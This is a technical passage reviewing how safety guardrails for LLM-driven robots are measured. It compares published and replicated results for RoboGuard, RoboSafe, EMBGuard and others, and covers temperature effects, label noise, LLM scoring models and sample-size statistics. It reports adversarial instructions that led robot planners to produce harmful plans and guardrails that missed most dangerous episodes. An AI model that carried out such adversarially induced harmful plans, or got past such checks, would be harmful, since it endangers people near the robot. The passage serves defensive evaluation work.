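On some other tasks, researchers have found that temperature has almost no effect. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models made claims that their cited sources did not support, or wrote code that used functions that do not exist. Claude Opus 4.5's average rate was 60.0% at temperature 0 and 59.6% at 1.0. The rate for GLM-4.7, an open model, stayed between 77.1% and 77.5% at three temperatures.

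*Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) asked four open models 1,094 questions about facts that sources disagree on, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. An answer counted as complete if it gave every documented version. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 changed the share of complete answers by less than half a percentage point in each model.

These results don't contradict Larsen's, because both teams compared averages. For Qwen3.6-35B, one of the models that Pan and colleagues tested, the number of complete answers fell from 175 at a temperature of 1 to 173 at 0. Two answers could have got worse with nothing else changing, or 50 could have got worse while 48 got better. The team's significance test measures the imbalance between gains and losses, so it would not detect many changes that cancelled out. A robot's owner would notice them, because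 the same command would work one day and fail the next.

The tests also stopped at a temperature of 1.0, whereas the steep fall in accuracy that Cacioli found came at 2.0.

A model's average score on a test can combine answers that stay the same across runs with answers that change. In *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026) gave three models 21 multiple-choice physics questions, repeating each question 30 times at a temperature of 0.7. Gemini 3 Flash answered 17 questions correctly on every run, and GPT-5.2, with its reasoning turned off, answered 10 correctly on every run. Other answers varied; for example, Gemini 3 Flash answered a question about a liquid on a slope correctly in 57% of runs.

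Some errors recurred in every run. GPT-5.2 chose the same wrong answer to a question about relative velocity in all 30 runs, although 84% of students had answered it correctly. Tufino and colleagues attribute most of the models' complete failures to misreading the drawings rather than to weak physics. A guardrail could make a similar error by misreading a camera image. If it mistakes a doll for a bag, as GPT-6 Sol did while controlling a robot, running the check 30 times may give the same wrong verdict every time.

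Changing a single word could affect the answer more than random sampling did. GPT-5.2 answered one question incorrectly in 97% of runs when it contained the word "comoving", but correctly in 80% of runs when "attached" replaced that word. Repeating only the original question would have suggested high confidence and missed the effect of the wording.

### When a builder cannot set the temperature to 0

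Larsen recommends low temperatures for safety-critical uses, which is reasonable where a builder can choose the temperature. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can set it freely, but companies that host models on their own servers sometimes restrict it.

According to Tufino and colleagues, OpenAI's reasoning models reject a temperature setting when the user asks for medium or high reasoning effort, meaning a longer chain of thought before the answer. They could fix GPT-5.2's temperature only by turning off its reasoning. A builder using GPT-5.2 as a checking model therefore had to choose between controlling the temperature and letting the model reason. Fan and colleagues describe the temperature of the GPT models as not configurable and used the default, even for versions without reasoning.

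The evidence so far suggests that turning reasoning on is better, although none of it concerns safety verdicts from hosted reasoning models. In the physics test, GPT-5.2's average accuracy rose from 73% to about 85% when Tufino and colleagues turned reasoning on. On one question, it rose from 7% to 90% at high effort. The usual answer to that question changed from wrong to right, but about one run in ten was still wrong, so reasoning did not remove the variation between runs.

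More reasoning does not always help. On legal questions, Fan and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 made unsupported claims 46.4% of the time without reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Claude Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at all three levels they tried. In a study by She and colleagues, longer reasoning barely reduced the number of verdicts that changed when a guardrail read extra documents. A builder who pays for high effort and accepts the added delay may get a guardrail that is no more consistent than it would be at low effort.

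Google lets users change Gemini 3's temperature but strongly recommends the default of 1.0. Its guidance, quoted by Fan and colleagues, warns that lower values may cause "looping or degraded performance", particularly on complex mathematical or reasoning tasks. A guardrail model that loops until it reaches its output limit never gives a verdict. Tufino and colleagues ran Gemini 3 at 0.7, then repeated the whole test at 1.0. The models made the same kinds of error, so the lower setting apparently did little harm on short questions. They did not test temperature 0.

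These restrictions concern models from the end of 2025. Pan and colleagues report using temperature 0 for the models they reached through hosted services, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reasoning effort set to high where they could adjust it. The rules may have changed between releases, or a service may have accepted the temperature setting without applying it. An ignored setting might also help explain why GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.6 Sol changed far more verdicts between identical runs than Claude Haiku 4.5 did when Weng and colleagues specified temperature 0. But DeepSeek-V3.2 changed its verdicts almost as often as the GPT models, so there may be another explanation.

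If the temperature is left unset, the model runs at a default value, which for Larsen's scoring model was 1.0, the highest in the experiment. A builder can measure how much a hosted model varies, without relying on its documentation, by sending it the same borderline commands 20 or 30 times through the service that the robot will use. Even 30 repeats would have about a 21% chance of missing an error that the guardrail makes in one run out of 20.

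## The same guardrail measured by its authors and by others

Most of the experiments so far changed only one part of a safety check. When a second team tests a published guardrail, the commands, the robot, the safety rules and the definition of failure may all change at once. RoboGuard, in which a language model writes constraints and an ordinary program enforces them, is a useful example because three other teams have tested it and their results differ widely.

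### RoboGuard in its authors' tests

Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard on the planner of a wheeled robot that could travel, map its surroundings and inspect objects. GPT-4o served as both the planner and the checking model. They used the 70 harmful instructions from the temperature experiment, which included secretly watching someone and entering a hazardous area. They ran each instruction on three simulated maps (a small indoor space, a large indoor space and an outdoor area), for 210 attempts per condition.

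Without a guardrail, the planner refused nearly all of the harmful requests when the team stated them plainly, and only 1.3% succeeded, but adversarial versions succeeded in 92.3% of attempts. RoboGuard cut this to 2.3%, or about five attempts in 210. The success rate was 5.2% when the adversary could see RoboGuard's map, rules and constraints.

On the physical robot, adversarial instructions produced harmful behaviour in all 35 attempts without RoboGuard and in none of the 35 with it. The planner completed all ten safe tasks with RoboGuard running, both in simulation and on the robot. The simulated tasks included inspecting a plant, finding a place to sit and checking whether a door was closed. None of them required the robot to approach a person or move an object, so they gave RoboGuard few opportunities to raise a false alarm.

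The harmful behaviours also closely matched RoboGuard's three rules, which cover privacy, physical harm and hazardous areas. The team rewrote the rules to test RoboGuard in other settings. For a disaster-response robot, they dropped the privacy rule and added one against obstructing first responders, then tested whether the robot would block an exit or enter a hazardous area. Across this setting and a construction site, one harmful behaviour got through. These tests measure how well the model applies a rule that already covers the danger, so they don't show what happens when no rule covers it.

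### Tests by two rival teams

Obi and colleagues included RoboGuard in the benchmark for their own guardrail, SafeGate. RoboGuard, again running on GPT-4o, authorised 39 of the 100 unsafe commands and blocked 21 of the 83 safe ones. This gives a recall of 61%, a false positive rate of 25% and a separation of about 0.9. A guardrail that wrongly blocked a quarter of safe tasks would allow all of ten unrelated safe tasks only about 6% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation for the perfect score in the RoboGuard paper's tests. The two tests probably used different kinds of safe task.

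Obi and colleagues also describe comparing RoboGuard's constraints with each command before any planning, whereas RoboGuard normally checks a finished plan. Because RoboGuard cannot ask questions, it had to authorise or block every command, and it authorised 15 of the 21 that SafeGate deferred.

In a separate simulator test, RoboGuard authorised 28 of 30 hazardous tasks. The 28 included every task that was dangerous because of missing information or because of how it left the room, such as with an object where someone could trip over it.

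Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026) propose another competitor, RuleGraph, in *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*. They came much closer to repeating the original experiment, using the same 70 behaviours and robot actions, with GPT-4o as planner and checking model at temperature 0, but they generated new adversarial instructions. Harmful plans got past RoboGuard in four of the 70 attempts (5.71%). This is close to the result from Ravichandran and colleagues, who counted about three in 70 when they tested the same configuration on office-building maps alone.

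The rival team then wrote 97 longer instructions for a household robot, most of which combined legitimate steps with a dangerous one. RoboGuard allowed something dangerous in nine of them (9.28%). It handled only 16 correctly, because the team required the robot to refuse the dangerous part and still complete the rest. RuleGraph, which separates the dangerous part from the rest, handled 81 correctly and allowed nothing dangerous. The requirement suits RuleGraph better than RoboGuard, which accepts or rejects a plan as a whole.

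Taheri and colleagues traced every harmful plan that got past RoboGuard to a wrong constraint. In one case, the danger was an oven left running with its door open, and the checking model wrote:

`G(!switchoff(oven))`

This means "never switch the oven off". The program enforced the constraint correctly and approved the plan. Ravichandran and colleagues had diagnosed their own failures the same way. Some of those failures arose in scenes where the model needed to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool.

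Another case is harder to explain. The plan moved a carbon monoxide detector off its power outlet, which disabled it. The checking model wrote a constraint against switching the detector off, but it also wrote one requiring the detector to end up on a closet shelf, which was the aim of the harmful instruction. RoboGuard's checking model is not supposed to receive that instruction, so either it produced this requirement by coincidence or the re-test gave it information that the original design withholds.

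### A benchmark of six guardrails

In October 2026, Wang and colleagues published a comparison of six guardrails, none of them their own. They took 300 safe and 300 unsafe household tasks from SafeAgentBench, an existing collection, and ran them in a 3D simulator with more than 80 floor plans, where the robot could perform 17 actions. The unsafe tasks cover ten kinds of hazard, including fire, electric shock and poisoning. The team also turned the unsafe tasks into five sets of adversarial instructions.

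GPT-4o planned the robot's actions in one round of tests and DeepSeek-V3.2 in the other. In each round, the team ran the robot without a guardrail and then with each of six guardrails, one at a time. Two of them, EMBGuard and Llama Guard 3 Vision, are fine-tuned classifiers. The team tried each classifier on the command and on the finished plan, with and without a camera image, giving eight configurations between them. RoboGuard, RoboSafe, AgentSpec and MADRA had one configuration each, for a total of twelve. AgentSpec uses fixed rules without a language model, and MADRA has several language-model agents debate the command.

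With GPT-4o as the planner, RoboGuard's bypass rate was 82.05%, meaning it never intervened in about four of every five unsafe episodes. Yet harm occurred in 23.85% of the episodes, compared with 47.74% without a guardrail. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower harm rate to RoboGuard's replanning, which lets the planner try again after a plan is rejected.

That explanation conflicts with their definition of a bypass. If RoboGuard rejects a plan and asks for another, it has intervened, so the episode should not count as a bypass. According to the published figures, RoboGuard intervened in about 18% of episodes. Even if all of those episodes would otherwise have ended in harm, the harm rate could have fallen only from 47.7% to 29.8%. The mismatch is larger when DeepSeek-V3.2 is the planner. RoboGuard intervened in about 7% of episodes, but the harm rate fell by 18 percentage points, from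 41.91% to 23.70%.

The team may have counted an intervention only when RoboGuard finally stopped the episode. A rejected plan followed by an acceptable one would then count as a bypass, and the 82% would overstate how much RoboGuard missed. Measured by the harm rate, which does not depend on how interventions are counted, RoboGuard prevented about half of the harm, compared with more than 97% in its authors' simulation.

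### Why RoboGuard's results differ

The table sets out how four of the tests differed.

| | Ravichandran and colleagues | Obi and colleagues | Taheri and colleagues, household instructions | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result with RoboGuard | 2.3% | 39% | 9.3% | 82% and 24% |
| What the team counted | Successful harmful attempts | Unsafe commands authorised | Harmful plans that passed | Episodes without intervention, and episodes with harm |
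| Safe inputs blocked | None of ten tasks | 25% | Not tested for RoboGuard | 3.3% with DeepSeek-V3.2 planning |
| Robot actions | Travel, mapping, inspection | Assistance, navigation, manipulation | Nine household actions | 17 household actions |
| Planner | GPT-4o | None in the main test | GPT-4o | GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| Checking model | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | Not named |
| Testers | RoboGuard's developers | SafeGate's developers | RuleGraph's developers | A team with no guardrail in the test |

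The choice of checking model cannot explain the range from 2.3% to 39%, because GPT-4o did the checking in all three of those tests. OpenAI may have changed GPT-4o between experiments, but a change large enough to explain the gap would probably have affected the repeat of the 70 behaviours too.

That repeat also makes bias unlikely to be the main cause of the difference. Taheri and colleagues had a rival guardrail to promote, yet their figure on the original behaviours was close to the one in the RoboGuard paper. The team that had no guardrail of its own found far more harm.

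On the same episodes in the October benchmark, RoboGuard scored 82% when the team counted missing interventions and 24% when it counted actual harm. Obi and colleagues counted only the guardrail's decision, so RoboGuard got no credit for dangerous commands that a planner would have declined.

Hazards, rules and robot actions are harder to separate because they changed together. For a robot that only travels and inspects things, a ban on one destination is often enough to prevent harm. A household robot can cause a fire through a sequence of harmless-looking steps, and the checking model has to write a constraint that links those steps. The rules may also be a poor fit for a home. RoboGuard's original three don't cover damage to property, for example, and neither Obi and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues list the rules they used. To find out how much the rules matter, a team would have to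 run the household tasks twice, once with the original rules and once with rules written for a home.

When Taheri and colleagues changed the instructions and robot actions but kept the same models, RoboGuard's failure rate rose from 5.71% to 9.28%. These rates come from four and nine failures, so chance could easily produce the difference.

### RoboSafe blocks the danger and almost everything else

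*RoboSafe* (2025) presents a guardrail that checks each action just before the robot carries it out. A language model that can read images processes the scene, retrieves similar past cases and writes short logical conditions, which a program then tests. The published experiments used SafeAgentBench and the same simulator as the October benchmark, with GPT-4o as the planner, so they resemble the re-test more closely than RoboGuard's did.

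| | *RoboSafe* | Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o planning | Wang and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2 planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm without a guardrail | 84.1% | 47.7% | 41.9% |
| Harm with RoboSafe | 4.8% | 5.8% | 15.1% |
| Safe tasks completed without a guardrail | 96.2% | 64.8% | 61.9% |
| Safe tasks completed with RoboSafe | 89.0% | 11.3% | 20.7% |

The first column averages results from three types of planning software given plainly worded dangerous instructions. With adversarial instructions, the harm rate in the authors' tests was 5.2%. The claim about preventing harm therefore held up well when GPT-4o did the planning, but the claim about safe tasks did not.

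RoboSafe had the lowest bypass rate of all the guardrails in the October benchmark, 7.24%, but it blocked safe tasks almost as often as dangerous ones (91% against 93%), a separation of about 0.1. Blocking nine tasks out of ten at random would have worked nearly as well. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the planner, RoboSafe blocked about 77% of the dangerous tasks and 75% of the safe ones, so it was no better at telling them apart.

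Several changes could have caused this. In the original tests, RoboSafe used Gemini 2.5 Flash as its checking model and gave it camera images. Wang and colleagues ran RoboSafe on text alone and do not name the checking model. The original planners also worked step by step and reacted to what happened, while those in the re-test listed their actions in advance. Removing the camera images seems a plausible cause, since RoboSafe normally uses them to list the objects in view and properties such as sharpness, but no experiment has restored the images and kept everything else the same.

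The authors had also tuned RoboSafe on similar tasks. They compared several checking models on safe and unsafe tasks from SafeAgentBench and kept the best one. They chose a setting for the memory search the same way, and started the memory with eight examples from that collection. They kept those examples apart from the test tasks, but choosing a model and a setting by their test scores still tends to inflate the final score somewhat.

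Results in the RoboSafe paper also depended strongly on the type of hazard. The guardrail correctly refused 89.9% of tasks with an immediate danger, such as pouring water on a laptop. On longer tasks where the danger came from the order or timing of steps, such as leaving a stove on, the robot produced a safe plan only 36.7% of the time, up from 10% without a guardrail.

AgentSpec is a useful comparison because it appears in both papers and contains no language model. RoboSafe reports that AgentSpec correctly refused about 25% of dangerous tasks and reduced the completion of safe tasks from 96% to 91%. In the October benchmark, it intervened in about 20% of dangerous episodes and 3% of safe ones. In both tests, it missed most of the danger and seldom interfered with safe tasks. One guardrail is limited evidence, but its fixed rules removed one source of variation between the two laboratories.

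### EMBGuard with and without a picture

*EMBGuard* claims accuracy close to that of much larger models, with fewer false alarms. On 329 real scenes, it reports accuracies of 51.6% for its 2-billion-parameter model and 54.3% for its 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 55.8% for GPT-5.1 and 58.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These scores are all low, since guessing would be right about half the time if the scenes were evenly split between risky and safe. People reached 85.6% on a sample of the same scenes.

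The lower false-alarm rate is a more useful advantage. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged 83.3% of the harmless cases, which would make a household robot nearly useless.

EMBGuard missed most dangerous episodes in one outside test and blocked most safe plans in another. When Wang and colleagues gave it a picture and a finished plan, it missed 66% of the dangerous episodes and blocked 19% of the safe ones. When Chen and colleagues had it check plans step by step, it missed 13% of the dangerous plans and blocked 65% of the safe ones. The number of checks per plan probably explains much of the difference.

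Wang and colleagues isolated the effect of the camera by running EMBGuard and Llama Guard 3 Vision on the same tasks with text alone and with text plus an image from the robot's camera. This table shows the results for finished plans when GPT-4o was the planner. The last two columns are calculated from the two error rates.

| Guardrail and input | Bypass rate | False positive rate | Separation | Threshold position |
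|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, text | 44% | 22% | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Llama Guard, text and image | 66% | 12% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| EMBGuard, text | 38% | 31% | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| EMBGuard, text and image | 66% | 19% | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Adding the image made both classifiers miss more danger and raise fewer false alarms. For Llama Guard, this was almost entirely a shift in the threshold. EMBGuard also had a higher threshold, but it became worse at distinguishing safe plans from unsafe ones, even though its training had used images throughout. The bypass rate also rose when the classifiers judged commands instead of plans, and when DeepSeek-V3.2 did the planning.

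Wang and colleagues suggest that the pictures mostly show harmless household objects, which dilute the warning signs in the text. Harmless Wikipedia passages had a similar effect in the tests by She and colleagues.

This result does not show that guardrails work better without a camera, because the unsafe tasks in this benchmark generally state the danger in words, so a picture adds little that the guardrail needs. Watering a plant, by contrast, becomes dangerous if there is a power strip underneath, and a guardrail that receives only the text "water the plant" cannot detect that. A benchmark made up of such tasks might reverse the result.

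The experiment also shows the effect of the guardrail's position. With text input in both cases, Llama Guard wrongly blocked 2.7% of safe tasks when it read the command and 21.7% when it read the finished plan. Wang and colleagues think the action words in a detailed plan may look riskier out of context. A false positive rate measured at one position therefore can't be assumed to hold at another, even for the same classifier on the same tasks.

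### The same ranking under two planners

The strongest evidence of stability in the October benchmark is that its overall ranking of the twelve configurations was the same with either planner. To rank them, Wang and colleagues averaged five scores for each configuration: bypass rate, harm rate, false positive rate, completion of safe tasks and running time. Llama Guard, which read only the text of the command, ranked first, and RoboSafe ranked last.

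Two unrelated rankings of twelve items would almost never match exactly, so the agreement is not a coincidence. But part of it follows from the design, because a guardrail that reads the command before planning gets nearly the same input whichever planner comes next. For such a guardrail, the two rounds are effectively the same test. The top-ranked Llama Guard configuration had an average bypass rate of 40.00% in one round and 40.31% in the other.

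Its first place may not hold for ordinary household commands either. All the dangerous instructions were adversarial, while the safe ones were plain, so a classifier could score well by reacting to unusual wording. With GPT-4o planning, the guardrail's bypass rate ranged from 15% to 67% across the five sets and was highest on the set that read most like normal requests. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, which used no adversarial wording, the related model Llama Guard 4 missed about four-fifths of the dangerous plans.

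Some individual scores also changed a lot, which the average does not show. RoboSafe's bypass rate roughly tripled, from 7.24% with GPT-4o planning to 22.54% with DeepSeek-V3.2. MADRA's rose from 22.08% to 47.91%, which moved it from second place on that measure to the middle of the table. For a builder who cares mainly about missed dangers, the benchmark is much less stable than the overall ranking suggests.

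MADRA's result is puzzling because MADRA also reads the command before planning. Wang and colleagues attribute the change to adversarial instructions that differed between the planners. But on one of the five sets, Llama Guard's bypass rate barely moved, from 37.84% to 38.33%, so the instructions were probably the same or nearly the same. MADRA's rate on that set rose from 29.67% to 61.33%, and random variation between runs would rarely shift an average over about 300 tasks that far. The language model inside MADRA may have changed along with the planner, but Wang and colleagues do not say which model they used.

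EMBGuard and Llama Guard kept the same checking model in both rounds, so their steady results show only that they tolerate a different planner. These results are not evidence that RoboGuard would behave the same if a builder replaced GPT-4o as its checking model.

Taheri and colleagues come closest to testing that replacement. They switched from GPT-4o to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and repeated the original 70 behaviours. Harmful plans that got past RoboGuard rose from four to seven, and correct refusals fell from 58 to 51. But they changed the planner and the checking model together, and three extra failures in 70 could be chance. A cleaner experiment would give each checking model the same recorded plans from one planner.

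## Errors in the measurement: labels, scoring models and sample sizes

Two laboratories could publish different figures for the same guardrail even if its verdicts never changed. They might disagree about which commands are unsafe, use an unreliable method to decide whether harm occurred, or test too few commands for either figure to be precise.

### Who decides what is unsafe

Obi and colleagues describe the labels in their SafeGate benchmark as expert annotations, but they do not report how often the experts agreed with each other. They define a safe command as one that does not lead the robot into any foreseeable hazardous situation, and the hazards they list include distress, loss of dignity and tasks beyond the robot's abilities, as well as injury. If the annotators applied this definition, RoboGuard may have scored lower for allowing commands that its rules did not cover, whereas SafeGate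 checks for these hazards.

Wrong labels also limit the score a good guardrail can reach. If 5% of the commands labelled unsafe are really safe, a perfect guardrail allows them and gets a measured recall of 95%. The effect is much larger in recordings of ordinary use, where unsafe commands are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 household commands are unsafe, and annotators find all of them but also mislabel 1% of the safe ones. That adds 99 safe commands to the unsafe list, so the perfect guardrail appears to miss about half of the unsafe commands.

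Some benchmarks use language models as annotators. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had three models label chatbot prompts, reasoning and responses, and took the majority verdict. People relabelled an item only if no model in the majority had supported its verdict with an exact quotation from the text. An error that two models shared could therefore stay in the data if either had quoted the text correctly. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some noise may remain. They used these labels to rank 18 guard models, so a guard that repeated the annotating models' mistakes would have been marked correct on those items.

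### How to count a deferral

Obi and colleagues count a deferral as a block and leave the ambiguous commands out of precision and recall. The next table recalculates their results under two other rules. The published percentages imply 46 ambiguous commands, for a total of 229 commands, but the paper reports 230.

| Counting rule | SafeGate | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferral counts as a block: precision / recall | 94% / 100% | 71% / 100% | 58% / 100% |
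| Only a rejection counts as a block: precision / recall | 98% / 96% | 100% / 89% | 92% / 81% |
| Correct choice among allow, reject and defer, with ambiguous commands included | 81% | 76% | 54% |

GPT-4o's precision is 23 percentage points below SafeGate's under the first rule and slightly above it under the second. Under the third, GPT-4o trails by only five points overall. The second rule counts every deferred dangerous command as a miss, which is fair only if the user's answer would have let the command through.

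SafeGate also defers in two ways. It either asks the user for a missing fact or stops the task until someone adds a new type of hazard to its library. The published deferral rates combine the two, although the second would be far more disruptive for the user.

### When a language model marks the results

The SafeGate benchmark compares a guardrail's decision with a label. If the robot then acts, researchers also need a way to decide whether harm occurred. In the study of 23 planners by Zhang, Qu and colleagues, a program checked each plan against fixed danger conditions. When Wang and colleagues compared six guardrails, a program checked the simulator's state against a description of the harmful end state for tasks that had one. For the other tasks, GPT-4o decided whether the harm had happened by comparing the robot's actions with a reference plan.

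Both methods can miss harm. A program that reads the simulator detects only the harms the annotators wrote down. If they expected a wet laptop and the robot instead left the stove on, the program would record no harm. GPT-4o, which marked the results, was also the robot's planner in one round of tests. If it missed a hazard when planning, it might miss it again when marking.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested how well scoring models agree with people on chat text. The team gave four chatbots 100 harmful requests in plain and adversarial wordings. People rated the replies from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and replies rated 3 or higher counted as harmful. The team produced 2,370 of the 6,642 labels, and outside annotators produced the rest. The team reviewed 90 of the outside assignments and found 95% agreement on whether a reply was harmful.

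Developers usually validate a scoring model on ordinary replies, but the replies in a safety test can differ in three ways. Adversarial instructions may distort the text (attack shift), a different chatbot may write in another style (model shift), and some types of harm are harder to recognise than others (data shift). The study found that accuracy varied with all three. On replies to plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was 45% accurate for replies from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% accurate for those from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Guessing would have scored 50%, because half of the replies in this part of the test were harmful.

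Changing the threshold would not have fixed this. The team measured how often a scoring model gave a randomly chosen harmful reply a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, where guessing would give 50%. On Llama 3.1 8B's replies, the scoring model JailJudge did so 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the type of instruction. A majority vote would not have been reliable either, because on some requests the scoring models agreed almost unanimously and were still usually wrong.

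The scoring models' near-chance results apply only to replies that another scoring model, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful, because people labelled no others. This selection removed most of the obvious refusals, which are easy to mark, and kept the harmless replies that StrongREJECT had misjudged. By the paper's counts, people judged only 1,437 of the flagged replies harmful, or 22%. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless replies the wrong way round.) A published success rate based on StrongREJECT's flags alone could therefore be far too high.

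The annotators counted a reply as harmful if the chatbot tried to comply, even if its instructions would not have worked. Wang and colleagues' hazard success rate counts only cases where the harmful outcome occurs, so a scoring model that had learned the annotators' definition would overstate that rate.

False alarms also add up when researchers try a request many times and count it as a success if the scoring model flags any reply. If the model wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, a chatbot that never complies would still appear to fail on 63% of requests after 100 attempts at each.

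Researchers can correct for a scoring model's errors if they know how common they are. Let t be the share of harmful episodes that it marks as harmful, f the share of harmless episodes that it marks as harmful, and q the share of all episodes that it marks as harmful. Then

true harm rate = (q − f) / (t − f)

Suppose a scoring model flags 24% of episodes as harmful and detects 80% of the episodes that are actually harmful. The true harm rate is 20% if the model wrongly flags 10% of harmless episodes, but only about 7% if it wrongly flags 20% of them.

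*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) and *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describe ways to combine a small set of human labels with a much larger set from a scoring model. The second uses these labels to test whether a failure rate exceeds a chosen limit, while controlling the risk of approving an unsafe model. But when t and f are equal, as they are for a scoring model that labels by coin flip, the formula divides by zero and a larger sample does not help. A scoring model's accuracy can also change with the system it scores, so the human labels should come from the same robot and guardrail as the rest of the test.

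### What a small number of failures can rule out

If a guardrail fails on a share p of dangerous commands, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

RoboGuard let no harmful behaviour through in 35 attempts on a physical robot, which gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 8.2% on its failure rate. SafeGate blocked all 100 unsafe commands, which gives a bound of 3.0%. Getting the bound below 1% takes 299 independent trials without a failure. False alarms are subject to the same uncertainty. RoboGuard blocked none of the ten safe tasks in the original tests, but its false positive rate could still have been as high as 26%, so the result is only just consistent with the 25% that Obi and colleagues measured.

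When a test does produce failures, its precision depends on the standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured rate and the true one:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

In the temperature experiment, harmful behaviour got past RoboGuard in 3 of 70 attempts, or 4.3%. By the usual 95% standard, this result is compatible with any true rate from about 1.5% to 12%. The standard error would be 1.5 percentage points at a true rate of 1.5% and 3.9 points at 12%, so the observed rate is about two standard errors from each limit.

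Ravichandran and colleagues report 3 failures in 70 as 4.3 ± 0.7%. The standard error for that sample is 2.4 points, so the 0.7 must measure something else, perhaps the variation between repeated runs.

Researchers can calculate how many attempts they need before a test, and *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing test results, includes a function for this. By the standard formula, a team would need about 500 independent attempts at each temperature to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 4.3% to 8.6%.

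### Rewordings are not independent trials

RoboGuard's 35 physical attempts used five rewordings of each of seven behaviours. The checking model never reads the instruction, so all five rewordings may give it nearly the same problem. The longer list used in simulation includes a request to knock a shelf onto someone twice, in identical words.

A standard approximation for the effective number of trials is

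effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of rewordings per behaviour and ρ is the correlation between their results. If ρ is 0, every rewording counts as a new trial. If ρ is 1, all rewordings of a behaviour succeed or fail together.

| Correlation between rewordings | Effective trials out of 35 | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | about 12 | 23% |
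| 1 | 7 | 35% |

The true correlation is unknown, but a missing constraint would probably affect several rewordings of the same behaviour. The RoboGuard paper does not break down the three failures in the temperature experiment by behaviour. If all three came from one behaviour, saying that RoboGuard mishandles one of seven behaviours would describe the result better than saying that it fails 4.3% of the time.

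Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined three language-model tests in which groups of questions shared a passage or were translations of one question. Accounting for these groups made the standard errors 1.1, 1.9 and 3.05 times as large. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. To address this, it resamples whole questions, with all their paraphrases, when estimating uncertainty.

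The episodes in the comparison of six guardrails are also clustered, because Wang and colleagues turned the same 300 unsafe tasks into five sets of adversarial instructions. With GPT-4o planning, harm occurred in 23.85% of the nearly 1,500 episodes with RoboGuard. The margin of error is about ±2 points if the episodes are independent and ±5 if the five versions of a task always end the same way. The fall from 47.7% without a guardrail is much larger than either margin. But differences of two points or less between guardrails, such as 20.1% for one Llama Guard configuration and 19.7% for one EMBGuard configuration, are too small to rank them.

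### Comparing two models on the same commands

If two guardrails judge the same commands, researchers can compare them command by command. McNemar's test ignores the commands on which both are right or both are wrong. Suppose guardrail A alone is right on b commands and guardrail B alone on c. If they are equally good, each of these commands is like the toss of a fair coin, and the statistic

(b − c)² / (b + c)

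exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

Obi and colleagues report a McNemar statistic of 9.0 for SafeGate and RoboGuard on the 83 safe commands. SafeGate allowed 15 more of these commands, so it must have allowed 20 that RoboGuard blocked and blocked 5 that RoboGuard allowed. A split of 20 to 5 is strong evidence of a real difference on this benchmark. SafeGate also allowed six more safe commands than SELP, another guardrail in the test. That split was 10 to 4, which gives a statistic of 2.6, so chance could plausibly explain the difference.

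This test requires both models' results on each plan, not just their averages. Suppose model A judges 170 of 200 plans correctly and model B judges 180 correctly. If only B is right on 12 plans and only A is right on 2, the statistic is 7.1 and B is probably better. If those counts are instead 30 and 20, the statistic is 2.0 and the gap could easily be due to chance.

Pairing helps most when both models tend to do badly on the same items. Under Miller's formula, pairing halves the variance of the difference (the square of its standard error) if the two models' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5.

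Testing many pairs can also produce false positives. The twelve configurations in Wang and colleagues' benchmark form 66 pairs, so even if all twelve were equally good, about three pairs would show a significant difference at the 5% level by chance. *evalci* corrects for every comparison a researcher could have made, including unreported ones.

### More runs or more commands

Repeating each command reduces only part of the uncertainty. In Miller's analysis, the variance of an average score is

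(V + S/K) / n

Here n is the number of items and K is the number of runs of each. V measures how much the average result differs from item to item, and S measures how much the result varies between runs of the same item. Adding runs reduces only the S term, whereas adding items reduces the whole expression. If the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across items, a second run of each item cuts the variance by one-third, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

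A guardrail that gives the same verdict on nearly every run has an S close to zero. Running 35 commands ten times each would then produce 350 verdicts but hardly more information about new commands than running each command once. The repeats are still needed to measure how often a verdict changes, as Larsen did with refusals.

Miller also advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. Greedy decoding turns a 60% chance of a correct answer into 100% and a 40% chance into zero, so it removes S but can increase V. In the example above, V triples, and one greedy run of each item gives an estimate no more precise than one sampled run would. Builders should therefore test at the temperature the robot will use.

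### What a report must state

To reuse a published result, a builder needs the following details.

| What the report should state | Why a builder needs it |
|---|---|
| The exact version of the checking model, planner and scoring model | A newer release may have a different threshold |
| The full prompt, safety rules and inputs, including any images | Each of these can change verdicts |
| Temperature, top-p, reasoning effort, output limit, and the service or processor | These affect how much verdicts vary between runs |
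| The number of different commands, rewordings of each, and runs of each | The error margin depends on how many trials are independent |
| Counts for every combination of label and verdict, with deferrals separate | The builder can apply another counting rule or base rate |
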